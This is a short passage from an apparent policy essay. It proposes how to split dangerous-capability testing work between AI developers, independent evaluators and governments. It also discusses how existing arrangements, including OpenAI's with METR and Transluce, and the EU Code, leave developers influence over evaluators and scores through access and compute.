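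If the work were divided this way, the developer would connect its model to the test, explain which tool format and memory settings it needs, and supply versions that don't refuse requests. The evaluator can check this advice by running the test with and without it. The evaluator would choose the tasks, score the answers and decide when to stop trying to improve the result, since the developer has a stake in all three. Governments would handle tasks that depend on secret knowledge of weapons. On a dangerous-capability test, a second team could try to get a higher score before the developer relied on the first result.

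OpenAI's agreement with METR is fairly close to this, but OpenAI still chose the training run and must agree to the access. The EU Code similarly leaves the developer to appoint its outside evaluator. Money can matter as much as access. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs. A developer that also decides how much computing to provide controls the token budget, and so has some control over the score.
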